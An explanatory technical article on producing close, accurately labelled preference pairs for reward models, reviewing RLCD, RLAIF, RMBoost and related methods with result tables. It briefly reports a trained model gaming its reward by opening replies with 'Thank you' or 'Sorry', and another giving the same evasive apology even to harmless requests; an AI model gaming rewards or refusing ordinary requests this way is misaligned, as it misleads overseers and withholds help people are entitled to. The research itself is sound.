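# Using controlled generation to produce labelled preference data near decision boundaries

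## Preference pairs, reward models and the decision boundary

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training so that people find its responses more useful and less harmful. Developers have no formula for a good response, so they collect comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of one request, two responses to it, and a label marking the better response. Developers use many of these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which scores individual responses. They then adjust the language model by trial and error until its responses score higher.

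Some preference pairs are more useful than others for training a reward model. If one response is plainly better, a partly trained reward model probably ranks the two correctly already. A pair of nearly equal responses can train it to make a finer distinction, but labellers are also more likely to get such a pair wrong. Controlled generation, which steers a language model's output towards or away from an attribute such as politeness, may avoid this problem. A developer could steer the same model slightly differently for each response, producing two responses of similar quality, and predict which is better from how each was steered.

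### From pairs to scores

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response a advises blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water and treating it with detergent before the wash. Response b recommends a hot wash straight away, which can set the stain. An annotator marks a as better, which is a purely relative judgement. Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense; both responses may be right, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison. The mark also doesn't record how much better a is. Some early projects asked annotators to grade their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, but Lambert explains that they still reduced the grade to a binary signal before training. The training data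 then looks the same whether a is slightly better or far better.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with an output layer that produces one number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the common arrangement: the model reads the request and the response, and the developer takes the score from the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). It scores each response separately. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, then turns the two scores r(a) and r(b) into a probability:

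P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the advice about cold water scores 2 and the advice about the hot wash scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that a wins is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Equal scores give exactly 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give about 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula.

For each pair, training raises the probability that the reward model assigns to the response marked as preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and therefore recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects. The raw score is not an absolute measure of quality.

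The formula also explains the interest in close pairs. Under the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the marked response), the gradient with respect to the difference between the two scores has a size of one minus that probability. This is 0.05 for a pair that the model already separates by 3 points in the right direction and 0.5 for a pair with equal scores, ten times as much. Wrong labels can therefore do more harm than correct labels do good. If the reward model correctly puts response a ahead by 1 point, a correct label produces a gradient of size 0.27, while a mistaken one produces a gradient of size 0.73 in the wrong direction.

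### Two meanings of "decision boundary"

The term "decision boundary" comes from classification, where it marks the point at which a classifier assigns both classes equal probability. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) used a classifier to check whether they had steered a model towards positive or negative film reviews. Their classifier was BERT, a small language model, with further training on reviews from the film site IMDb. Such a classifier should place "A joy from the first scene to the last" well inside the positive class and "The acting is superb and the script is a mess" near the boundary.

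For a preference pair, the boundary is the point where both responses deserve the same score. Let D be the true quality of one response minus that of the other on the attribute of interest. The boundary is D = 0, and a close pair is one whose D is near zero. Whether a pair is close has little to do with where each text falls on its own. Two rapturous reviews are both far from the sentiment classifier's boundary, but it may be hard to say which is more positive, so they make a close pair. A rapturous review and a mixed one make an easy pair, even though the mixed one sits almost on the boundary for single texts. Steering both responses towards the middle of a scale is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a close pair.

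Another drawback of D is that nobody can observe it, so practitioners substitute something they can measure, typically a model's uncertainty. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on reward models that judge pairs by generating text, starts from a pool of about 109,000 pairs and sets aside 5,000 "boundary comparisons" for reinforcement learning. A pair qualifies if the reward model, after a first round of training, judges it correctly in two to six of eight attempts. Such a pair is hard for that model, but its two members need not be close in quality. For example, the pool includes pairs of computer programs in which one is correct and the other has a deliberately inserted bug. The quality difference is large because only one program works, but a reward model that overlooks the bug could easily split its eight judgments. The lower limit of two probably also helps exclude mislabelled pairs, since a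 label may well be wrong if the model's judgments contradict it nearly every time.

### Two sources of labels

A judge label is a label that a person or a model gives after reading both finished responses. People were the original judges, and their labels can be unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes them as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry; two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a false answer for its confident tone.

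In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a language model makes the comparison. Anthropic described the approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Its researchers gave a "feedback model" the annotators' task as a multiple-choice question and used the answers as labels for harmlessness. They kept human labels for helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture, and left the rest of the RLHF procedure unchanged. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), about sixteen written principles guided the feedback model, and Google researchers later extended AI labels to helpfulness and summarization.

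To create a prompt label, the developer gives the model two different prompts and marks the response from the better prompt as the better response, without comparing the two responses. In a simple example from Lambert, the developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, then asks for a goldfish poem without that condition. The first poem becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one, and the request stored with the pair includes the condition. This label is almost certainly correct, because a model that isn't given the condition will hardly ever meet it by accident, and a few lines of code can confirm it. For an attribute like harmlessness, a prompt only changes how likely the response is to have that attribute. A model told to give a harmful answer sometimes gives a harmless one, in which case the prompt label may be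 wrong.

Judge labels are wrong when the judge misreads the texts, while prompt labels are wrong when the generating model does not follow the prompt or when the response meant to be worse happens to be better. A developer can reduce the first kind of error by finding a better judge, but this does not reduce the second.

### Why close pairs get bad labels

In ordinary RLAIF, both responses come from the same prompt and differ only because the model samples its words at random, so they are often very similar. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) give an example in *RLCD* from data they generated with LLaMA-7B. A user wants to make an insulting claim about someone. One response suggests posting the insult as a tweet, and the other suggests a more general insult. Both help the user do something unethical, and neither seems clearly better. The same model, acting as judge, gave the second response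 a probability of about 0.58 of being better. That preference seems arbitrary, but its margin was at the 60th percentile for the dataset, so more than half of the labels rested on a weaker preference. LLaMA-7B was a small model even in 2023, so the example doesn't show how well current models judge, but any judge will find some pairs too close to label reliably.

RLCD (Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation) avoids the problem by generating each pair from two opposed prompts and labelling it according to those prompts. The resulting labels were cleaner. On helpfulness pairs from the 7B model, 68% agreed with a separate reward model trained on human preferences, compared with 56% for RLAIF. However, the pairs are easier to tell apart, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They expect classifiers to benefit from examples near the decision boundary, but add that avoiding such examples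 may be better if nobody can label them accurately.

### The 2023 suggestion

Section 5.2 of the RLCD paper suggests a way to get pairs that are both close to the boundary and accurately labelled. The suggestion comes up in the discussion of an experiment in which Yang and colleagues replaced the prompt labels on their contrasted pairs with judge labels. This did a great deal of damage with the 7B model but was a workable alternative with a 30B model, which they attributed to the larger model's better judgment near the boundary. They wrote that at that size one might mix the two kinds of label, or use a method such as PREADD to adjust the strength of the two prompts and so "obtain accurately labeled preference pairs closer to the classification boundary".

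PREADD, which shares two authors with RLCD, uses a number to set how strongly a prompt influences the output. At full strength, the two prompts give RLCD's well-separated pairs. At zero, the prompts have no effect, so both responses come from the same distribution and a prompt label is right half the time. An intermediate strength might bring the responses closer together while keeping most of the labels right.

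Yang and colleagues did not test this. They generated no pairs with PREADD, tried no intermediate strengths and trained no reward model on the result. The suggestion takes up part of one sentence and opens with "it may also be possible". They also did not specify whether the labels should come from the prompts or from a judge. If the labels come from the prompts, weakening the prompts to bring the responses closer together also makes the labels less reliable. If the labels come from a judge, weakening the prompts does not directly harm their accuracy, but the judge must be able to tell near-equal responses apart.

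Two related remarks in the same paper are also untested. In the closing discussion, Yang and colleagues propose that, given a strong enough judge, one could push the two responses closer together than RLAIF gets them by chance. Adjusting prompt strength alone cannot do this. If the model samples the two responses independently and their spread in quality stays the same, reducing the strength to zero only reproduces RLAIF's pairs. Getting closer pairs requires selecting among many samples or starting the second response from the first. Yang and colleagues also suggest in an appendix that larger models may need more weakly worded prompts, but their experiments used the same prompts for the 7B and 30B models.

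The evidence for PREADD does not fill the gap either. Pei and colleagues tested it on toxicity, gender bias and the sentiment of film reviews, always on single continuations. Their main experiments either reversed a prompt's influence or doubled it, whereas RLCD would need to apply a prompt at a fraction of its normal strength.

Later researchers have made the contrast within preference pairs adjustable, though not always to bring the two responses closer together. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) generates the chosen response from a prompt that asks for an answer worth ten out of ten, and the rejected one from a prompt that names another score, which a developer could in principle raise or lower. In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) push the model's internal representations in opposite directions for the two responses, with a coefficient that sets the intensity. They wanted clear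 distinctions between chosen and rejected responses, so they used the coefficient to widen the difference, whereas the RLCD suggestion would narrow it.

Carrying out the suggestion would take five steps:

1. Generate two responses to the same request under two settings that push in opposite directions on one attribute, and keep the settings alike in every other way.
2. Set the control strength, by trying several values and looking for those that bring the responses close together while the text stays fluent.
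3. Label each pair by the prompt that produced each response, by a judge, or by both.
4. Check a sample of the labels against careful human judgments, with the closest pairs counted separately. This is also the time to look for shortcuts, features such as length or a stock phrase that predict the label without being the attribute of interest.
5. Train the reward model on the pairs that survive, and compare it on held-out human comparisons with a reward model trained on the same number of easy pairs.

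## Generating and labelling a pair with two opposed prompts

RLCD's results show how well prompt labels work at full strength, before anyone tries to bring the two responses closer together.

### One request from start to finish

RLCD's data also includes a conversation with the user who wanted to make an insulting claim about someone. The user first asks for the best way to ruin a person's reputation, and the assistant suggests forging a document. The transcript ends with "Assistant:" after the user's latest message, and LLaMA writes the continuation.

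Yang and colleagues turned the transcript into two prompts by inserting a short description in parentheses before the final colon. The description was "ethical and moral response" in the positive prompt and "unethical and immoral response" in the negative one. They wrote sixteen such pairs for harmlessness, modelled on the sixteen principles from *Constitutional AI*, and drew one at random for each request. They also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns. The positive prompt therefore labels the advice to forge a document "unethical", so a model that follows the pattern should give a more ethical response next. The negative prompt labels the same advice "ethical", so the "unethical" response that follows should be even worse.

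LLaMA-7B writes one response to each prompt. With the positive prompt, it called the user's plan "a bad idea for multiple reasons" and warned of serious consequences for the other person's life. With the negative prompt, it encouraged the user to go ahead, but added that the claim had no justification. The developer marks the response to the positive prompt as preferred. The developer must remove the descriptions from the prompts before training, because a reward model could otherwise use them to predict the label.

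Many pairs are messier than this one. In another, a user wants help vandalising a mailbox. Given the positive prompt, LLaMA-30B offered "lots of ways" to help but declined to be specific. Given the negative prompt, it berated the user for not knowing right from wrong. It isn't obvious that the first response is less harmful, but it is still labelled that way. The second response also contains the words "unethical, immoral, illegal", which closely match one of the sixteen negative descriptions. If responses often echo their prompts like this, a reward model can learn to detect the echoed wording.

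The remaining steps are ordinary RLHF. The reward model, which the RLCD paper calls a preference model, starts as a copy of the original LLaMA. The last stage trains the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on requests with no added description. A penalty for drifting from the original model limits how much the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

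### Why the two prompts should look alike

Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired attribute, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. The first rule creates the prompt gap, which is the difference in average quality between the two sets of responses. The second keeps the responses from differing in other ways.

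Yang and colleagues advise developers to prioritise similar wording in the two prompts, even if this weakens the contrast, because RLCD amplifies small differences between them. In preliminary experiments, some of the descriptions in the prompts mentioned politeness, and the trained model soon began most of its responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which was an easy way to raise its reward. They then removed many of the references to politeness.

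Another reason to prioritize similar wording is that more data can't correct the bias that different wording can introduce. If the negative prompt also makes responses ruder, shorter or more formal, that difference runs in the same direction across pairs, and training on more of them reinforces the shortcut. Too weak a contrast in the attribute makes more labels wrong, but the errors go in both directions, so a larger dataset can partly average them out.

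The third task in the paper, writing story outlines, shows how hard the rule is to follow. One positive prompt introduces "a possible outline with some interesting twists and turns", and its negative counterpart introduces "a very generic outline". Another negative prompt has the assistant announce an outline on a slightly different topic. Yang and colleagues accepted these looser matches because every prompt ended with "1.", which made both responses at least begin as numbered lists.

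### The 2023 experiments

Yang and colleagues ran experiments on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, with about 40,000 requests for each. They generated the pairs with LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B, neither of which had been trained as an assistant. They always trained LLaMA-7B on the resulting data, so the runs with 30B data also test how well a larger model's outputs can be used to train a smaller one.

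The RLCD paper compared its method with RLAIF and with context distillation. In context distillation, LLaMA-7B learned to imitate the responses from the positive prompts, without rejected responses or a reward model. For each comparison, people rated 200 pairs of final outputs on an eight-point scale, and GPT-4 picked the better output in each of 1,000 pairs.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is RLCD's average human score. The two methods' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. The second figure is the share of pairs in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD.

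| RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmlessness requests | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B data | 5.62 / 84.8% | 4.64 / 71.0% | 5.88 / 85.4% | 5.97 / 78.5% |
| Context distillation, 7B data | 4.51 / 69.7% | 4.69 / 67.7% | 5.73 / 89.5% | 5.67 / 71.8% |
| RLAIF, 30B data | 4.71 / 60.3% | 4.50 / 55.3% | 4.51 / 47.8% | 4.76 / 35.9% |
| Context distillation, 30B data | 4.80 / 64.5% | 4.88 / 69.3% | 5.72 / 74.9% | 5.78 / 62.2% |

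With 7B data, RLCD easily beat RLAIF on all three tasks. With 30B data, human raters saw little difference, while GPT-4 preferred RLAIF on helpfulness and outlines. The helpfulness result, 52.2% to 47.8%, could be chance in a sample of 1,000. The outline gap, 64.1% to 35.9%, is too large to be chance, but it conflicts with the human ratings, which slightly favoured RLCD. On the 200 outline pairs that both people and GPT-4 judged, they agreed only 59% of the time. Taken together, the 30B results don't clearly favour either method. This fits the explanation that RLCD mainly helps when the model is a poor judge, since LLaMA-30B was better at judging responses than LLaMA-7B.

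RLCD also beat context distillation on helpfulness and outlines at both sizes, which suggests that the rejected responses add something that good examples alone do not. On harmlessness with 7B data, however, the human scores were nearly equal, at 4.51 and 4.49. Some of the lead on helpfulness may come from length, because RLCD's final models wrote much longer responses than the context distillation models.

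### How well the reward models agreed with people

Close pairs are supposed to improve the reward model, so the reward models matter more here than the final outputs. Yang and colleagues tested theirs on 2,000 human-labelled pairs, measuring how often the reward model scored the response people preferred higher than the other. On harmlessness, RLCD's reward model matched the human preference on 52.4% of pairs when trained on data generated by a 7B model and 55.9% with data from a 30B model, compared with 35.6% and 45.7% for RLAIF. On helpfulness, RLCD's reward model matched it on 64.4% and 66.7% of pairs, compared with 60.6% and 66.2% for RLAIF.

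The harmlessness gap looks large mainly because RLAIF's reward model was right only 35.6% of the time, which is worse than chance and means it learned to favour the wrong response. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model, when asked which response is "less harmful", may react to the word "harmful" and choose the worse one. They add that several of the judging instructions also asked for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. RLCD's 52.4% is barely above chance, and a separate reward model trained on human preferences agreed with only 54% of its harmlessness labels at that size. On helpfulness at 30B, the lead of half a percentage point is too small to mean much.

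Yang and colleagues removed the harmlessness gap by showing the 30B judge a few worked examples before each judgment. The agreement of RLAIF's reward model reached 57.0%, slightly above RLCD's 55.9%. The language model trained this way often gave the same evasive apology to every kind of request, including a harmless remark about a flight to Atlanta. GPT-4 rated it more harmless than RLCD's model in 57.9% of comparisons and less helpful in 56.9%. At 7B, the worked examples raised RLAIF's agreement to only 40.6%.

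### Is the contrast responsible?

RLCD differs from RLAIF in several ways, and its lead might come only from the positive prompt producing better responses to learn from. To check this, Yang and colleagues ran RLAIF with both responses drawn from RLCD's positive prompt. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 81.2% of comparisons on harmlessness, 89.9% on helpfulness and 81.0% on outlines, about the same as against ordinary RLAIF. The researchers also tested whether the form of the labels explained the lead, because RLCD labels one response the winner, while their RLAIF labels were probabilities, often close to one half. Rounding the RLAIF labels to a winner and a loser made little difference, and GPT-4 preferred RLCD in 85.3%, 87.5% and 71.3% of comparisons on the same three tasks.

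These controls rule out the positive wording and the label format as explanations. They don't separate the effect of the contrast between the responses from the effect of a weak judge, because LLaMA-7B still judged the pairs in both controls. Yang and colleagues ran neither control at 30B, where the judge was better.

A third experiment suggests that RLCD's advantage over RLAIF may be small for a developer who already has some human labels. When human-labelled pairs made up 20% of the data for both methods, GPT-4 preferred RLCD in 68.9% of harmlessness comparisons and 55.8% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 84.8% and 85.4% without the human pairs. These results come from small 2023 models, so later replications are stronger evidence.

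### Replications on newer models

At least three teams reran RLCD in 2024, each as a baseline for its own method, so they had little reason to tune RLCD carefully.

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues at Google (2024) ran the most direct test of the reward model. They generated pairs with PaLM 2-L, a far more capable model than LLaMA-7B, trained four different reward models on them, and measured accuracy on three datasets covering question answering, general assistance and summaries of Reddit posts. RLCD's pairs gave more accurate reward models than RLAIF's in nearly every combination of model and dataset, usually by 2 to 5 percentage points and in one case by more than 10. They also beat pairs from West-of-N, which samples a pool of responses to one request and pairs the best with the worst, but only by about 3 points at most. RLCD's advantage over RLAIF therefore persisted with a stronger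 generator, although the 30B results might have suggested it would disappear.

In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with Llama 2 at 7B and 13B, after training both models to follow instructions. They scored the final outputs with a public model that rates harmfulness, so lower scores are better. On requests from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset, the 7B models scored 6.12 with RLAIF, 3.58 with context distillation and 3.32 with RLCD. The order was the same at 13B and on a second set of requests. As in the original human ratings for harmlessness, RLCD was only slightly ahead of context distillation.

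The third replication, in *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is less favourable. It used Yi-34B-Chat to generate the pairs and Yi-6B-Chat as the model to improve, both already trained as assistants. *PopAlign* compared each method with its own, so a score below 50 means the method lost to PopAlign more often than it won. RLCD scored 47.2 on helpfulness, above the original Yi-6B-Chat's 36.0, but 35.9 on harmlessness, below the original's 48.4. Another table in the paper swaps the names of the two columns, so the decline may have been in helpfulness instead. Either way, training on prompt labels made an assistant worse on one of the two attributes that the prompts targeted.

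Wang and colleagues also checked the labels on 200 pairs generated from short contrasting descriptions like RLCD's. GPT-4's choice matched the prompt label for 75.5% of the pairs. The choice of PairRM, a reward model that compares responses side by side, matched it for 56.5%. Because these figures differ so much, neither is a reliable measure of the accuracy of prompt labels on its own.

### What later methods changed

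Wang and colleagues got much better agreement by having the model first write down how one would produce a good or bad answer to the particular request, and then write the answer. GPT-4 agreed with 91.5% of the resulting labels and PairRM with 85.5%. They argue that a fixed description creates the same contrast for every request, while the written thoughts are tailored to each one. But the thoughts may also push the two responses further apart, which would make any label easier to get right, and the researchers didn't measure the distance between the responses.

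Liu and colleagues kept the prompt label and added a check. They ask how much more likely the model is to produce each response under the positive prompt than under the negative one. If a₁ is the response from the positive prompt, a₂ the response from the negative prompt and q the request, the score is

R = log [π(a₁ | p₊, q) / π(a₁ | p₋, q)] − log [π(a₂ | p₊, q) / π(a₂ | p₋, q)]

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a response and p₊ and p₋ are the two prompts. Suppose a₁ is a thousand times as likely under the positive prompt as under the negative one, and a₂ is ten times as likely under the negative prompt. With natural logarithms, R is 6.9 + 2.3, or 9.2.

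A score of 9.2 is low. Among PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with scores between 0 and 10, GPT-4 judged the response from the positive prompt to be better only 35% of the time, though this figure may count ties as losses. For pairs scoring above 30, the rate was 80%. Pairs whose scores show little difference between the prompts therefore have the least reliable labels, which counts against weakening the prompts. R is also an imperfect measure because it sums over all the tokens in a response, so it tends to be larger for long responses.

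The score still matched human labels far more often than Llama 2 7B did when asked which response was better. On pairs the model had generated itself, the score's sign matched 79.4% of the labels, compared with 56.8% for the model's answers. On text from other sources, the score's agreement with human labels fell to 51.0%, so it cannot serve as a general judge.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the reward model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs themselves, and modified it to require a wider separation where R is larger. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's responses to RLCD's by 43% to 25%, with the rest tied. The check probably contributed less to this than the switch to DPO, since removing the check led to a 30% to 17% loss against the full method, while replacing DPO with PPO led to a 42% to 15% loss. Returning to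 a single prompt for both responses led to the largest loss, 53% to 24%.

Shen and colleagues raise a different objection to opposed prompts. A reward model will spend its working life scoring responses to plain requests, but RLCD trains it on responses to prompts that nobody will use. They show that this amounts to training on ordinary pairs with a weight on each:

β = [Pr(y₊ | x, I₊) × Pr(y₋ | x, I₋)] / [Pr(y₊ | x) × Pr(y₋ | x)]

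Here x is the request, y₊ and y₋ are the two responses, and I₊ and I₋ are the added instructions. If the negative instruction makes a particular rude answer ten times as likely as normal, that answer counts ten times as much in training. The calculation ignores wrong labels, so it describes only part of the problem. But it gives another reason to use weaker prompts, because β approaches 1 as the control strength falls to zero, whether or not the closer pairs are useful in themselves.

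Their remedy is to add an instruction for only one of the two responses. The model answers the plain request, then rewrites its answer to be better or worse, as the developer decided in advance, with guidance on several aspects such as relevance and completeness. This used about 30% more tokens than RLCD. Reward models trained only on these pairs were usually slightly more accurate than those trained on RLCD pairs, by up to 3 points, but for one of the four reward models, RLCD was slightly ahead on all three datasets.

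In *Just Say What You Want*, the model writes both responses during its own training, so the pairs keep up with it as it improves. Its two prompts are much less opposed than "harmful" and "harmless", since even the prompt for the rejected response asks for a "good" one. *TIS-DPO* (2024) and *RLCSD* (2026) apply the contrast to individual tokens instead of using it to label whole responses. *TIS-DPO* uses opposed prompts to create a positive and a negative version of one model, then compares them to estimate how much each token should count in DPO. *RLCSD* contrasts the model's behaviour when given a correct solution with its behaviour when given an incorrect one. Adding this contrast raised average scores on mathematics and logic puzzles in all three training methods tested.

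*OSPO* (2025) applies labelling by prompt to image generation. Two images sampled from one prompt often match it equally well or equally badly, so choosing between them adds noise, a problem that also affected RLAIF. OSPO therefore alters the prompt by replacing, swapping or dropping a detail. For example, "a red cup on a blue table" might become "a blue cup on a red table". The method labels the image from the original prompt as preferred and the image from the altered prompt as rejected. Because the prompts differ only in that detail, the images can be alike in most respects and still have a clear order.

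## Narrowing the difference by wording and editing

Many commercial interfaces return only finished text, so developers cannot adjust the probabilities of individual tokens the way PREADD does, but they can choose the prompt. To get a response that is only slightly worse than another, they can ask for a slightly worse answer, ask a slightly different question, or have the model edit a good answer. Editing gives the most control over the difference, and wording gives the least.

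### Asking for a slightly worse answer

The simplest change is to soften RLCD's negative prompt. In the earlier example of the wine-stained cotton shirt, the good answer was to blot, rinse in cold water and apply detergent. If the prompt asks for a helpful answer with one minor omission, the model might leave out the detergent. It might also omit nothing, or omit something unimportant. The developer can't tell in advance how much the word "minor" will lower the answer's quality.

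In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such words. They took good answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 requests, and had a language model rewrite them with errors at four levels of severity. Two larger models scored a sample of the rewritten answers, apparently out of ten. Rao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to avoid the rewritten answers and averaged its results on seven benchmark measures, which came to 64.3 before this training.

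| Errors requested | Score from Qwen2.5-72B | Score from DeepSeek-V3 | Benchmark average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 7.30 | 7.43 | 66.4 |
| Moderate | 7.05 | 7.22 | 67.4 |
| Major | 6.51 | 6.93 | 68.5 |
| Critical | 3.46 | 4.73 | 64.4 |

More severe wording lowered the average quality, but in very uneven steps. Going from "minor" to "major" lowered the average score by less than a point with either judge, while going from "major" to "critical" lowered it by two or three. Where the average step was as small as the one between "minor" and "moderate", many individual answers probably fell in the wrong order.

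On average, the smallest errors weren't the most useful for training. This is weak evidence against very close pairs, because some answers with "minor" errors may have contained no real error, and wrong labels would then explain the lower average. The results also varied by task. "Minor" errors gave the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, but on the easier problems of GSM8K they left the model 8 points worse than before training. Rao and colleagues also trained the language model directly, so the experiment doesn't show how a reward model would respond.

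Prompting a model to make subtle errors may not produce errors that are hard for a reward model to detect. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, collected some inaccurate answers from ordinary prompts and others from prompts with an added instruction to make subtle factual errors. Reward models scored lowest when all the inaccurate answers came from ordinary prompts, so the deliberate errors were easier to detect than the natural ones.

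### Asking a slightly different question

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had similar trouble while building a reward model. They report in *Nemotron-Cascade* that telling strong models to write subtly wrong answers "was unsuccessful", but don't say how it failed. They got their bad answers by changing the request instead.

Wang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the user's request into a related one, so that the correct answers to the two requests would look as similar as possible but the answer to the new request would be wrong for the original. A further prompt checked whether the two requests meant the same thing. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a newer and stronger version, then answered the new request, and the older DeepSeek-V3 answered the original. The researchers labelled the older model's answer as better.

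The stronger model wrote the bad answer in each pair because the two answers would otherwise be too easy to tell apart. If it had written the good answer instead, a reward model could presumably have predicted the label from writing quality alone.

For the wine stain, the altered request might be how to get cooking oil out of a cotton shirt. The stronger model recommends washing-up liquid and a hot wash, which is good advice for oil and reads like competent stain advice. But the hot wash can set the wine. The two answers look alike, so the pair is hard to judge even though one is much worse for this user. *RightDiff*'s programs with inserted bugs also make pairs that are hard to judge but not close in quality.

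Making the altered request more similar to the original doesn't reliably solve this. If the new request is about wine on a cotton tablecloth, the correct answer hardly changes. It could still pass the check, since a shirt and a tablecloth are different things. The stronger model would then be answering effectively the same question, probably better than the weaker one, but its answer would still be labelled "worse". So when the alteration is too small, the label is probably wrong.

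The training set had 82,000 pairs. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, both of which have human labels, so roughly 36,000 must have been generated. HelpSteer3 originally contributed 40,000 pairs, but Wang and colleagues removed those that annotators had rated as equally good. This discarded the closest human-labelled pairs, even though they added generated pairs to make the task harder.

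The resulting reward model, built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 95.2% on the original RewardBench, compared with 92.0% for a 7B version. The published ablations compare only the underlying language models and never remove the generated pairs, so it is unknown how much of the score is due to the altered requests.

### Editing a good answer

When the two responses come from separate prompts, they can differ in ways the developer never intended. Giving the model the first response and telling it what to change makes this less likely. Shen and colleagues took this approach in their RMBoost method, in which a model rewrote its own answer to be better or worse. The editing prompt listed the aspects of quality on which the second answer could differ.

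For question answering, the list covered relevance and coherence, factual accuracy, and completeness. The prompt let the model choose which to make worse. A developer who wants a smaller difference could name a single aspect. If the first answer to the wine question has all three steps and the prompt names completeness, the second answer might keep the blotting and the cold rinse but omit the detergent.

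RMBoost's small lead over RLCD became more consistent when Shen and colleagues mixed the generated pairs with human-labelled ones. Across four reward models and three datasets, RMBoost was best or tied for best among the generation methods in all twelve comparisons. Its lead over RLCD reached 4.7 points on question answering but never exceeded 1.6 on the other two datasets.

Shen and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered for one reward model, Gemini-Nano-1. The table shows the model's accuracy with human-labelled pairs alone and with generated pairs added.

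| Training data | Question answering | General assistance | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| Human pairs + RLCD | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| Human pairs + RMBoost | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |
| RMBoost without named aspects | 63.7% | 88.3% | 75.8% |
| RMBoost without the final filter | 67.4% | 89.1% | 77.3% |

When the prompt asked only for a good or bad response, without naming aspects, RMBoost lost its advantage over RLCD. Telling the model what to change therefore seems to matter more than showing it the first answer. Adding more generated data can also make the reward model worse, as it did in a pilot study on question answering that used seven generated pairs for every human-labelled one.

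The filter in the last row used a model to judge each finished pair and removed pairs where the model's choice contradicted the intended label. It removed about 25% of RMBoost's pairs but under 5% of RLCD's. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because RLCD changes only one aspect at a time. Another possible reason is that an edited answer stays closer to its source, which makes it harder to judge which of the two is better. In that case, the filter would remove some correctly labelled close pairs along with the mislabelled ones.

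Editing also reduces the mismatch between training pairs and ordinary responses. Only the second response comes from a special prompt, so the weight β, which for RLCD involved both responses, becomes

β = Pr(y₂ | x, y₁, l, I) / Pr(y₂ | x)

where y₁ is the first response, y₂ the edited one, l the chosen label and I the editing instruction. The median β was closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD. It also varied more, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign of diverse responses, although by their own formula it means that some pairs count for far too much or too little.

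None of this tests close pairs directly. Shen and colleagues wanted the second response to be "sufficiently distinct" from the first, and they didn't vary the size of the edit.

### Keeping the edit small

Other researchers have made much smaller edits, mostly in subjects where a small change can make an answer wrong. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes RISE, a method in which a model replaces, swaps or deletes about ten tokens in each step of a correct solution to a mathematical problem. A filter then discards steps that have changed too much. RISE labels the edited solution as wrong, on the assumption that almost any change to a number or symbol makes it wrong. Some changes do not, such as swapping the numbers in 3 + 4.

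After DPO training on these pairs and on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, Qwen2-7B-Instruct improved from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH. Xu and colleagues had to add a term to the training loss, because DPO can make the correct solution less likely along with the wrong one when the two texts are nearly identical. A separate reward model doesn't have this problem, because it scores text without generating it.

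Formal proofs allow a more reliable check. One example in *FormalRewardBench* (2026) swaps two hypotheses in a one-line proof that a < c follows from a < b and b < c. The swap causes a type mismatch, so a proof checker can automatically confirm that the edited proof is invalid.

For ordinary prose, the developer has to rely on instructions. A prompt in *PAIR* (2026) tells the model to introduce a subtle reasoning error while keeping the tone, format and length. *EnGRICH* (2026) has a stricter prompt for revising a response according to a written critique. The prompt forbids the model to answer the question, improve the style or fix any error that the critique doesn't mention, and tells it to check its changes against the critique before replying. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes an earlier version of this prompt.

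How well models follow such instructions is harder to establish. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement, from a study that edited responses to find out which features a reward model favours. GPT-5-mini added a behaviour to one response or removed it from another, and two models rated 50 pairs from 1 to 10 on whether the edit made the intended change and no others. With a plain instruction, additions averaged about 9.4, while removals averaged 8.0 from one judge and 8.4 from the other. Removals rose to 9.3 and 9.2 when He and colleagues first dropped unsuitable cases and then showed the editor the exact phrases to change. Marking the passage to delete would therefore probably help developers who make an answer worse by leaving something out.

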